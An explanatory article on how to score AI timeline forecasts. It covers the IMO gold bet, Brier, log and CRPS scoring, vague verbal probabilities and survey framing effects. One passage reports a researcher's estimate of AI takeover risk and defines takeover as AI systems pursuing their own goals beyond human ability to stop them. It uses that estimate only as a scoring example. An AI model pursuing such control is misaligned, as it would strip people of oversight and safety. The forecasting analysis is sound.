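# Scoring AI timeline forecasts that are undated, loosely dated or past their deadline

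## What a forecast needs before it can be scored

An AI timeline forecast is a statement about when AI systems will reach some milestone. The milestone may be as narrow as a score on a particular test or as broad as "artificial general intelligence", a term with many competing definitions. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have made such statements for decades, and people use them to decide how urgently to invest, regulate or prepare. Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened and putting a number on the error. Meteorologists do this routinely, but it is harder with AI, largely because many forecasts give no date or only a loose one, and others had deadlines that passed before the milestone was reached.

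Some AI forecasts are easy to score. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, looked for an event to which they gave clearly different odds. They chose an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) specifies that the AI must be built before the contest and win gold within the time limits at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano took to mean exactly 16% after emailing him.

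The event happened at the last opportunity, and Christiano conceded. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that it worked within the time limit and that the Olympiad's own coordinators graded its proofs. OpenAI announced the same score for its own model, but Axios noted in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) that OpenAI had not entered the competition.

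### Event, date, probability, judge

To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and someone to decide whether the event happened. The Olympiad forecast had all four, but each took more work than one might expect.

The event was a gold medal, and Christiano said beforehand that he would give Yudkowsky no credit for silver or bronze. The wording drew on the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build a gold-winning AI. Yudkowsky set aside its condition that the AI be open source, since a system can have the ability without being open source. Such details change the probability a good deal. Christiano put perhaps 20% on bronze or silver, 8% on gold and 4% on an AI solving the single hardest problem on the paper.

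The deadline was less clear, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's terms required an AI built before that July's contest. Early in 2025, traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, argued over whether a new model would count if it scored gold on the 2024 problems. Christiano answered that he would judge only on the 2025 Olympiad. He later wrote that he would have put the chance of gold at 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until December, and far higher if it could attempt those from any past Olympiad. In the end, a gold in July 2025 satisfied both men's wording.

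Forecasters who revise a probability also need to say which number they stand by. Christiano's snap judgment was that 2025 was out of reach. He then said less than 4%, and raised that to 8% after reading old papers and checking the medal thresholds. He made these changes within a week, with no news about AI in between.

The two men were themselves the judges, since the Manifold market was to resolve Yes if either acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano, who stood to lose, explained in his comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would decide. He would give no partial credit, and he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. If real doubt remained, he would settle according to his own probability that the answers deserved gold. These rules covered both Google's result and OpenAI's, which three former Olympiad medallists had graded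 at the company's request.

### What usually goes wrong

One can spoil the Olympiad forecast in several ways, and each has plenty of real counterparts.

Without a date, the forecast "an AI will win gold at the Olympiad" could never have turned out false, because its author could always reply "not yet". It has now come true, but equally so for someone who made it in 1990 and someone who made it in June 2025, so scoring it doesn't measure how well either of them predicted the timing. A loose date is a milder fault. "Within a few years", said in November 2021, clearly includes 2023 and excludes 2040, but two readers who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether it includes July 2025, and so about whether the forecast came true.

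A forecast also needs a probability. Early in the exchange, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI beat the challenge in 2024. That could mean 2% or 60%, and Christiano asked him for a number. A flat "AI will win gold by 2025" is hardly better, because read literally it means 100%, which few people who talk that way believe.

A forecast also needs a clearly defined event. Suppose someone had forecast that AI would "match the best young mathematicians" by 2025. A supporter could have declared success in July 2024, when two DeepMind systems reached silver standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although experts had first translated the problems into formal languages and the computation took two to three days. A sceptic could have denied success even after AI reached gold standard in 2025, because no AI solved that year's sixth problem and some students did. Chen (2026),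 in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that no AI got a perfect score until July 2026, when a model from the Chinese company RedNote did.

Even a clearly worded forecast can be hard to score fairly once its deadline has passed. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 gave a 60% chance that an AI would reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2024. The forecast resolved No, and AI reached gold about seven months later. A yes/no score treats this forecast the same as a 60% forecast for a milestone that is still thirty years away. Many people feel that the near miss deserves a better score, but a yes/no score can't measure how much better.

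### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. Two rules are standard for yes/no questions, and in the forms given here, a lower number is better for both.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (p − o)²

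Christiano's score is (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is (0.16 − 1)² ≈ 0.71. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and a 50% forecast gets 0.25 whatever happens.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For Christiano that is −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53, and for Yudkowsky −ln 0.16 ≈ 1.83. Its best value is also 0 but it has no worst value: a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens has an infinitely bad score. (Forecasts that spread probability over many possible dates need extended versions of both rules.)

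Other people had forecast the same achievement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and asked them when an AI would win Olympiad gold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave 2.3% to what happened and the experts 8.6%. Treating these as yes/no forecasts puts them on the same scale:

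| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier, gold won | Log, gold won | Brier, had there been no gold | Log, had there been no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Anyone saying 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

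Yudkowsky scored best of the four, but still much worse than a person who knew nothing and said 50%. Informed people score badly when an event they thought unlikely happens, which is a reason not to read much into a bad score on one question.

How much worse the superforecasters did also depends on the rule. Their Brier score is only about a tenth of a point above Christiano's, because a Brier score can't exceed 1. Their log score is 1.24 above his, a larger gap than the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky. A forecast of 0.1% would have a Brier score of 0.998, close to the superforecasters' 0.95, but a log score of 6.91. The choice of rule therefore matters quite a lot when people disagree about whether an early AI milestone has a 1% or a 10% chance.

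### Why the rule must make honesty pay

A simpler rule would give people as many points as the probability they put on the correct outcome, so that 80% on something that happens scores 0.8, but this rewards forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, published by a large forecasting site, illustrates the problem with a die. The chance of rolling a six is one in six, about 17%. A forecaster who says 17% scores 0.83 on the five other faces and 0.17 on the six, for an average of 0.72. A forecaster who believes 17% but says 5% scores 0.95 on the five other faces and 0.05 on the six, for an average of 0.80.

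If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states probability p, the expected score under this rule is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is linear in p, so the forecaster does best by saying 0% when the event is less likely than not and 100% when it is more likely than not. Christiano and Yudkowsky, at 8% and 16%, would both have done best to say 0%, and the record would not have shown their disagreement.

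A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score passes. Its expected value is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which changes with p at the rate 2(p − q). It therefore falls as p approaches q from either side and is lowest when the two are equal. A similar calculation works for the log score. For the die, with a true belief of one in six:

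| Stated chance of a six | Average points, naive rule (higher is better) | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | 0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | 0.139 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | 0.50 |

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best score only on average. On any single roll, the 5% forecaster will probably score better than the honest one, even under the Brier score, because five rolls out of six don't come up six.

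### How little one outcome can show

The same holds for the Olympiad. Suppose 8% was the right probability, given everything anyone could have known in early 2022. An AI would still have won gold in 8 of every 100 such cases, and Yudkowsky would have scored better in all 8.

Christiano had worked out in advance how much the result should count. The difference between two log scores measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster's probability over the other's. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so the difference is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained ln(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.09, or about an eighth of a bit. An onlooker who had thought the two equally likely to be right and took the scores at face value would have moved to odds of two to one for Yudkowsky. Christiano first wrote that rule into his post,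 then moved it to a footnote after a commenter objected that it was far too strong. He conceded that both forecasts rested on a few hours' thought, so they poorly represented the two men's wider views of AI.

A question like this one would favour Yudkowsky by 0.05 bits on average if his 16% were right, and Christiano by 0.04 bits if his 8% were right. At that rate, reaching odds of twenty to one, or 4.3 bits, would take roughly 90 to 105 independent questions, all with forecasts of 8% and 16%, and fewer if the forecasters disagreed more sharply. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay on how to identify good forecasters, gives a similar figure of about 100 questions for telling forecasters apart reliably.

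Luck in the choice of problems adds to the noise. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, and found the 2025 exam unusually lopsided, with five easy or medium problems and a very hard sixth. Only one other exam since 2000 had so many problems in the lower range. The same systems might have missed gold on a more ordinary exam, although the threshold might have been lower too. Christiano's 4% on the hardest problem scored well, with a Brier score of 0.0016. Yudkowsky gave no number for that problem, so their forecasts on it can't be compared.

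### Calibration

Many forecasts from one person can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events an 8% chance, about 8 in 100 of them happen. Calibration doesn't apply to a single forecast.

Calibration is valuable, but it isn't all that makes a forecaster useful. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* compares someone who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time with someone who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is far more useful because they distinguish likely from unlikely outcomes more sharply. The two forecasters' Brier scores are about 0.16 and 0.07 (AI Impacts uses a version of the score that doubles these figures).

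Even so, average scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions. Suppose 100 questions each concern a startling AI advance, and 8 of the advances happen. A forecaster who gives every advance an 8% chance, with no idea which 8 will happen, is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.07, as good as the expert's in the last example. The score is that good because so few of the advances happened. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

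AI forecasts also tend to come true together. If progress is faster than expected, it is faster on mathematics, coding and reading tests at once, and a forecaster who underestimated it will be wrong about all of them for the same reason. Metaculus may give a question less weight in a tournament when it is closely correlated with others there. Twenty AI forecasts by one person, all based on the same view of how fast the field is moving, may provide little more evidence of that person's skill than two or three would.

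## Forecasts with no date or no probability

Like the undated Olympiad forecast, "AI will eventually write a great novel" can come true but can't turn out false. One great novel by an AI would refute "AI will never write a great novel", but no number of years without one would confirm it. There are rare exceptions, such as a proof that a task is impossible, which would confirm a "never", or a permanent end to AI research, which would refute an "eventually".

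Adding a probability to an undated forecast doesn't help. Suppose a forecaster believes AI will eventually reach some milestone with probability q, but states p. A scorer can record a result only if the milestone arrives, so the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 1 whatever q is. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities on dated questions, but here it rewards everyone for saying 100%. Among settled cases, everyone who said "eventually" will also have been right and everyone who said "never" wrong, however good or bad their reasons.

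A date without a probability leaves a different escape. "AI could write a great novel by 2030" is consistent with both outcomes.

### Why people word forecasts this way

A commentator whose standing depends on what an audience remembers can benefit from vague wording, which earns credit if the event happens and does little damage if it doesn't. Christiano's 8% forecast for Olympiad gold left him with a Brier score of 0.85 on the public record. Someone who had called gold "possible, though I'd be surprised" would have had nothing to explain in July 2025 and could have claimed some foresight. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, mentions that people's preference for words over numbers may be strategic. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) complained that most people make few falsifiable public predictions for which anyone could hold them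 to account.

There are also more respectable motives for being vague. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who worked on the CIA's intelligence estimates, described colleagues who resisted his attempts to attach odds to words. He called them "poets" and sided with the "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The poets also argued that a phrase like "may well" suggests rough odds when nobody has the evidence for a definite figure. Kent called this fudging, but admitted that many readers are also poets and will miss a precise meaning even when the writer has worked hard to convey it.

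### What four forecasts leave out

In 2016 Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave businesspeople a rule of thumb. If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote in an article from Harvard Business School Publishing (2016), "we can probably automate it using AI either now or in the near future". The forecast has no specific date or numerical probability, and the event is also loosely defined. It could cover every such task or most of them, and "automate" could mean a laboratory demonstration or a product in daily use. In January 2017 Fortune (2017) summarised Ng as saying that it's "likely" a computer aided by AI can take over such a task, without even a loose date.

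Christiano gave more detail in November 2026, when he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". The deadline is therefore November 2029. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he also defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control and a person who wants to stop them is as powerless as one individual trying to stop the US military. He said it was hard to put a number on the risk, but that it would be "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He said he hoped it was lower because he hoped governments would slow development. A scorer can use the coin-flip probability only if development does continue at that pace. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported the "high risk" without the coin flip.

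Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, announced a change of mind that same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AIs as good as the best humans at AI research are "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away", and that AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030. The events are fairly clear and the dates are loose but usable, but Patel gives no probability. "A couple of years away" might be his middle estimate, with even odds that it takes longer, or a limit that he thinks AI will very probably beat. If AI hasn't reached that level at AI research by November 2028, the miss would count more heavily against the second forecast than the first.

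Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarised the researcher Ege Erdil as putting around 20% on an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AIs more competent than any human expert, and as having a median of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts concern different events, so 20% at the end of 2028 and 50% at 2040 are points on separate curves, and a line between them would not represent either forecast. Full automation could spread gradually without an explosion. Erdil might also think, for example, that there is only a 30% chance of an explosion ever happening, in which case his forecast for it would have no median date.

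The 20% also differs slightly from what Erdil said. In the transcript he gives "10-20%" over the next three years for a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve AI research so efficiently that progress accelerates enormously on a fixed stock of computing power. The summary keeps only the top of his range and moves the deadline forward by about eleven months.

### How differently people read the same words

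People mean different things by phrases such as "high risk" and "near future", so a scorer can't look up what a forecaster meant. Kent discovered this by accident after an American intelligence estimate in March 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, which startled him, because he and his staff had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

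David Wark later surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of them chose a probability within ten points of the most frequent answer. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found good agreement on some phrases and little on others:

| Phrase | Analysts' most frequent answer | Share of analysts within 10 points of it |
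|---|---|---|
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Expect | 80% | 64% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

This is fairly helpful for scoring Ng's "probably", which Wark put at 60 to 80%, but less helpful for scoring Patel's subtitle, "Why I now expect superintelligence by 2030".

Wark also asked about time phrases. Two thirds of respondents took "next year or so" to mean one to two years, and the rest said one to three. There was no consensus on "next few years", which 19% took to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. Later research suggests that the meaning of time words also depends on the event. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials (2025)* deals with words about the past, such as "recently" and "just", and notes that "just" can cover anything from a few minutes to several days,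 depending on what happened. The same is presumably true of "soon", so a reader who expects AI to transform the world may take the word to cover more years than a reader who expects a better photo tagger.

People can also disagree widely about what a probability word means when the stakes are high. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100, possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche counts as high for someone about to ski the slope. Christiano's "high risk" may work the same way, since a 10% chance of losing control of the world is high by almost any standard. A scorer who translates "high" as 80% may therefore penalise him for something he never meant.

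Official definitions of probability words differ, so they don't settle what a word means. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO. Putting numbers beside the words seems to help. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested several ways to do this on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities*. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a reanalysis of their data, also describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical intelligence assessment. Their interpretations matched the intended meaning significantly better when the text gave a numeric range, with or without the word, than when it gave only the word.

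For forecasts that people have already made in words alone, a scorer has four options.

### Asking the author

The obvious fix is to ask the forecaster for the missing detail, as Christiano did when he emailed Yudkowsky to turn "at least 16%" into 16%. A week after the Toronto lecture, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked Christiano how high he would put the risk of takeover. Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions.

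This answer covers one year, but the lecture was about three. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported both statements together, and a hurried reader could easily take 10% to be what "high risk" had meant. Together, the statements do limit what his three-year probability could be. It should be at least about 10%, because a takeover within one year is also a takeover within three. It should be no more than about 50%, his figure for the fastest development, if slowing down can only reduce the risk. If November 2029 arrives with no takeover, his Brier score will lie between 0.01 and 0.25. If there has been a takeover, probably nobody will score the forecast. In practice, then, the forecast can be scored in only one direction, like "never" and "eventually", so someone who cared only about the score would say 0%.

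Asking a forecaster to clarify works only before the outcome is known. If someone asked Ng today, his answer would reflect what he has seen of AI in the ten years since. In 2016, an interviewer could have asked him to list a hundred one-second tasks, pick a year, and estimate the share of those tasks that AI would be able to do by then.

### Having other people assign the numbers

When the author can't or won't answer, someone else can code the forecast, which means assigning it a date and a probability according to a rule. The best-known attempt for AI is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). From a collection of 257 predictions, they found 95 they could treat as timelines for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. They used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability, or the median expert's estimate when the forecast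 came from a group. If someone had dated only partial or superhuman AI, they used that date unadjusted.

These rules make old predictions comparable but discard the width of each forecast's range. "Between 2020 and 2060" and "between 2039 and 2041" both have a midpoint of 2040, though the second forecaster claimed to know far more. No rule worked for some phrases. Armstrong and Sotala had to judge from context whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. A forecast made in 2012 with that phrase gives 2027 if it is a range and 2042 if it is an end date.

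The anonymous online scoreboard Boys Who Cried AI has scored Ng's sentence. It gives "near future" a deadline of 2021 and marks the prediction wrong, on the grounds that automation of one-second tasks was still narrow and brittle in most real-world domains. Five years is a defensible choice, at the upper end of what Wark's respondents meant by "next few years". But the entry gives no rule for choosing five years, and it tests for success "in production", which Ng's sentence doesn't mention. A coder who knows the outcome can reach either verdict by choosing the deadline, so coders should ideally set the deadline before looking at the outcome, or at least without knowing who made the forecast.

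Having several people score the same forecasts shows how much the results depend on the scorer. Armstrong tested this with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described the world of 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), nine volunteers rated 172 of the book's predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. In a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil had counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%. Everyone used the same date, so the disagreement came from the wording and from what people believed about 2009. The two groups' shares of true or weakly true ratings were 12 points apart, but both were much further from Kurzweil's figure, which is a good reason not to let forecasters score their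 own vague claims.

With several coders, the order of averaging and scoring also matters. If two coders read "serious possibility" as 20% and 80%, the extremes among Kent's colleagues, averaging the probabilities first gives 50% and a Brier score of 0.25. Scoring each reading and then averaging the scores gives 0.34, whether or not the event happens. Under the first method, the forecaster gets a better score for being ambiguous, so the second is fairer to people who state a number.

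### Scoring the kindest and the harshest reading

A scorer can also decline to choose, and report the best and worst scores that the words allow. The estimate on Yugoslavia makes a simple case, since the attack never came: read as 20%, it scores 0.04, and read as 80%, 0.64. For Ng, the date and the event vary as well:

| Reading of Ng's sentence | Deadline | "Probably" | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
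| Kindest: AI can do most such tasks | End of 2026 | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Boys Who Cried AI's deadline and verdict, with Wark's commonest figure for "probably" | 2021 | 75% | False | 0.56 |
| Harshest: AI does all such tasks in daily use | End of 2018 | 80% | False | 0.64 |

A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, so the sentence could score very well or worse than an uninformed guess, depending on how we interpret it. Most of that difference comes from the deadline and the event. If we judge that the event happened in time, reading "probably" as 60% instead of 80% only worsens the score from 0.04 to 0.16.

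The method is more useful when only some forecasts in a set are unclear. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published a list of forecasts for 2017 with a confidence level for each, and scored them himself a year later. His Brier score was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by giving every forecast a 50% probability. Although he had tried hard to be specific, he found that several forecasts could be judged either true or false.

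Brundage had given 60% to progress on the video game StarCraft through deep learning, and mentioned that he expected one of the top three programs in an annual competition to use it. The fourth-placed program did. He couldn't tell from his own wording whether the top three was a requirement or an example, so he marked the forecast false. He also gave 70% to an AI scoring over 120% of a professional tester's score on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. One run of one system had already done so in 2016, but nobody could do it reliably, so he marked that false too. He marked three other forecasts true, all about average scores across dozens of Atari games. Marc Bellemare, an expert he consulted, pointed out that all three would be false if one counted only systems using the same amount of computing power as earlier ones.

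Brundage also decided not to count a minor forecast about which techniques would produce a breakthrough in transfer learning (applying what an AI learned on one task to another), because the breakthrough hadn't come. However, the twelve-term sum he published includes that forecast as a miss. Leaving it out gives a score of 0.21, and also counting the StarCraft and Montezuma forecasts as correct lowers that to 0.16. Keeping the minor forecast as a miss and marking the three Atari forecasts false raises the score to 0.31. Six disputable calls can therefore move his score from respectable to clearly worse than saying 50% every time, even though he was trying to make his forecasts falsifiable.

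### Refusing to score

The last option is to leave the forecast out. This is probably right for Ng's sentence, since readers can learn almost nothing about his judgement from a range of 0.04 to 0.64. Kent wanted analysts to do something similar when writing. They would use "possible", with no adjective, only for things whose odds they could not estimate, and readers would know not to look for odds.

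Routinely refusing to score vague forecasts can improve a forecaster's average, which gives forecasters a reason to word their riskiest claims vaguely. If a scorer drops the six disputable forecasts from Brundage's list, the remaining six have a Brier score of 0.19. The score falls to 0.12 if the scorer also drops the main forecast on transfer learning, which was for something "really impressive" and which Brundage called under-specified. He had been 70% confident of it and marked it as a miss.

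A scorer who refuses to score some forecasts should therefore publish the number of refusals next to the average. That number can be large, since forecasters may leave out probabilities often, as Brundage did in many of his forecasts from before 2017. He thought those forecasts had been "decent and reasonably well-calibrated", but he suspected he was biased and suggested that other people might assign the missing probabilities.

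## Forecasts as curves of probability over dates

The forecast "AGI in 2030" gives a date but not how sure the forecaster is or how far off the date might be. A fuller forecast gives a probability for every deadline, such as 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 90% by the end of 2040. This is a cumulative distribution forecast, written F(t), the probability that AI has reached the milestone by date t. The curve can level off but can't fall, because anything AI has done by 2030 it has also done by 2031. The survival probability, 1 − F(t), is the probability that AI has not reached the milestone by date t.

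Every point on the curve is a yes/no forecast with a deadline, like Christiano's 8% for Olympiad gold. A scorer can grade each point with the Brier score and then needs only a rule for combining the scores across deadlines.

### Medians, quartiles and "never"

The median is the date at which the curve reaches 50%. The quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%, and the forecaster puts half of the probability between them. The probability for any period is the curve's height at the end of the period minus its height at the start. In the example above, the forecaster gives 40% to the ten years from 2031 to 2040.

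A curve doesn't have to reach 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the event never happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that allowed for this by asking how likely it is that most members of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. The experts' median forecast for the date, if it does, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

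Those dates hold only if the event happens at all. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the full curve: 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. It reaches 50% in about 2057, so someone who quotes 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not is about seven years too early. (The calculation is approximate, because it combines medians from two questions and may not match any one expert's view.)

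In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Respondents could also tick "never". Only 1.2% did so for the 10% date, but 16.5% did for the 90% date. Someone who ticked it only for the 90% date has a probability curve that levels off below 90%, but may still think such machines are likely.

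Müller and Bostrom left out "never" answers when they calculated a median of 2075 for the 90% date. If they had counted "never" as later than any year, the median would have moved to roughly the 60th percentile of the years people gave. A mean can't include "never", and a few very late dates can distort it. For the 50% date, the median was 2040 and the mean was 2081, since respondents could choose any year up to 5000.

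### Asking for dates or asking for probabilities

Researchers can get points on someone's curve by fixing the probabilities and asking for years ("when will there be a 50% chance?") or by fixing the years and asking for probabilities ("what is the chance within 40 years?"). The two methods produce different curves, though they should produce the same one.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked half of its machine learning researchers when milestones would reach a given probability, and the other half how likely the milestones were within a given number of years. The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers asked for a year gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance, while those asked for a probability gave a median of only 30% at 40 years. The two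 medians can be compared this directly only because of a typo, as AI Impacts had meant to ask about 50 years.

If the two versions agreed, every figure in the last column below would be 50%:

| Milestone and survey year | Median years until a 50% chance | Median chance within that many years |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 2016 | 40 | 30% |
| Automating the job of AI researcher, 2016 | 50 | 10% |
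| Automating the job of truck driver, 2016 | 10 | 50% |
| High-level machine intelligence, 2023 | 20 | 30% |

Truck driving matches at ten years but not at twenty, where the two groups' answers were 90% and 75%.

The gap has persisted. In a 2019 follow-up, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that fixing the probabilities made timelines 57% shorter. The framing was the only significant predictor in a model that also included respondents' demographics and other features of the survey. The 2023 figures in the table come from Adamczewski's analysis of the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Researchers asked for the number of years until a 50% chance had halved their estimate, but those asked for the probability at a given number of years still gave 30% for that same length of time.

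Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presented the main results of the 2016 survey, found no clear guidance in earlier research and averaged the two. Grace, Stewart and colleagues also gave the versions equal weight when they reported the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In that survey, the fitted curves reached 50% after 17 years for the group given one version and 34 years for the group given the other. One possible reason for the gap is that asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will get there.

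A forecast of 30% will have a Brier score of 0.49 if high-level machine intelligence arrives within 40 years of the 2016 survey and 0.09 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The researchers' apparent skill therefore depends partly on how AI Impacts worded the question, so a scorer should record which version each person answered. Averaging the two forecasts gives 40%, which neither group forecast.

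### Filling in the curve

Each survey respondent gave only three points. To combine people who named years with people who named probabilities, Grace and colleagues had to turn each set of points into a curve. They used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and have a long tail of late dates. Two numbers determine a gamma curve, so it usually can't pass through all three points. They therefore chose the curve that minimized the squared differences in probability.

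A fitted curve can be close to a respondent's answers and still be quite wrong. Adamczewski describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. Measured by squared differences, that error is about the same as moving a 50% answer to 60%. But it cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski prefers curves that pass through every stated point.

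The table below shows three curves fitted to the forecast of 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2040, assuming the forecaster made it at the end of 2025. The first joins the points with straight lines. The second does the same on a logarithmic time scale, where going from two to four years after the forecast counts as much as going from four to eight. The third is the closest gamma curve.

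| By the end of | Straight lines | Straight lines, log scale | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 2028 | 23% | 28% | 24% |
| 2029 | 37% | 40% | 36% |
| 2030 | 50% | 50% | 47% |
| 2035 | 70% | 75% | 82% |
| 2040 | 90% | 90% | 95% |

The three curves stay within five percentage points of each other up to 2030 but are twelve points apart by 2035. After 2040, the probability depends entirely on which curve is used. Continuing the last straight line takes it to 100% in mid-2043, but the forecaster may have meant the last 10% as the chance that the event never happens.

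Adamczewski found that the type of curve made very little difference to the survey's overall result, because most of the individual fits were acceptable. Whether he took the mean or the median of the respondents' probabilities mattered much more. A scorer grading one person can't rely on errors averaging out, so it is better to ask that person for a few more points on the curve, including the chance of "never".

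### The CRPS: a Brier score for every deadline

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole curve. Take a series of deadlines, work out the Brier score at each one, and add them up. Suppose AI reaches the milestone during 2029. The outcome is then 0 for the deadlines at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028, and 1 for every later one. Using the straight-line curve:

| Deadline (end of year) | Forecast F | Outcome | Brier score |
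|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 0 | 0.003 |
| 2027 | 10% | 0 | 0.010 |
| 2028 | 23% | 0 | 0.054 |
| 2029 | 37% | 1 | 0.401 |
| 2030 | 50% | 1 | 0.250 |
| 2031 to 2035 | 54% to 70% | 1 | 0.738 in total |
| 2036 to 2040 | 74% to 90% | 1 | 0.178 in total |
| **Sum** | | | **1.63** |

The forecast scores worst on the 2029 deadline, but more than half of the total penalty comes from deadlines after 2030. The milestone had been reached by those dates, and the forecaster had left a good chance that it wouldn't be.

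Yearly deadlines are a convenience. With monthly deadlines, each Brier score would count for a twelfth of a year, and shrinking the gaps further turns the sum into an integral:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − o(s))² ds

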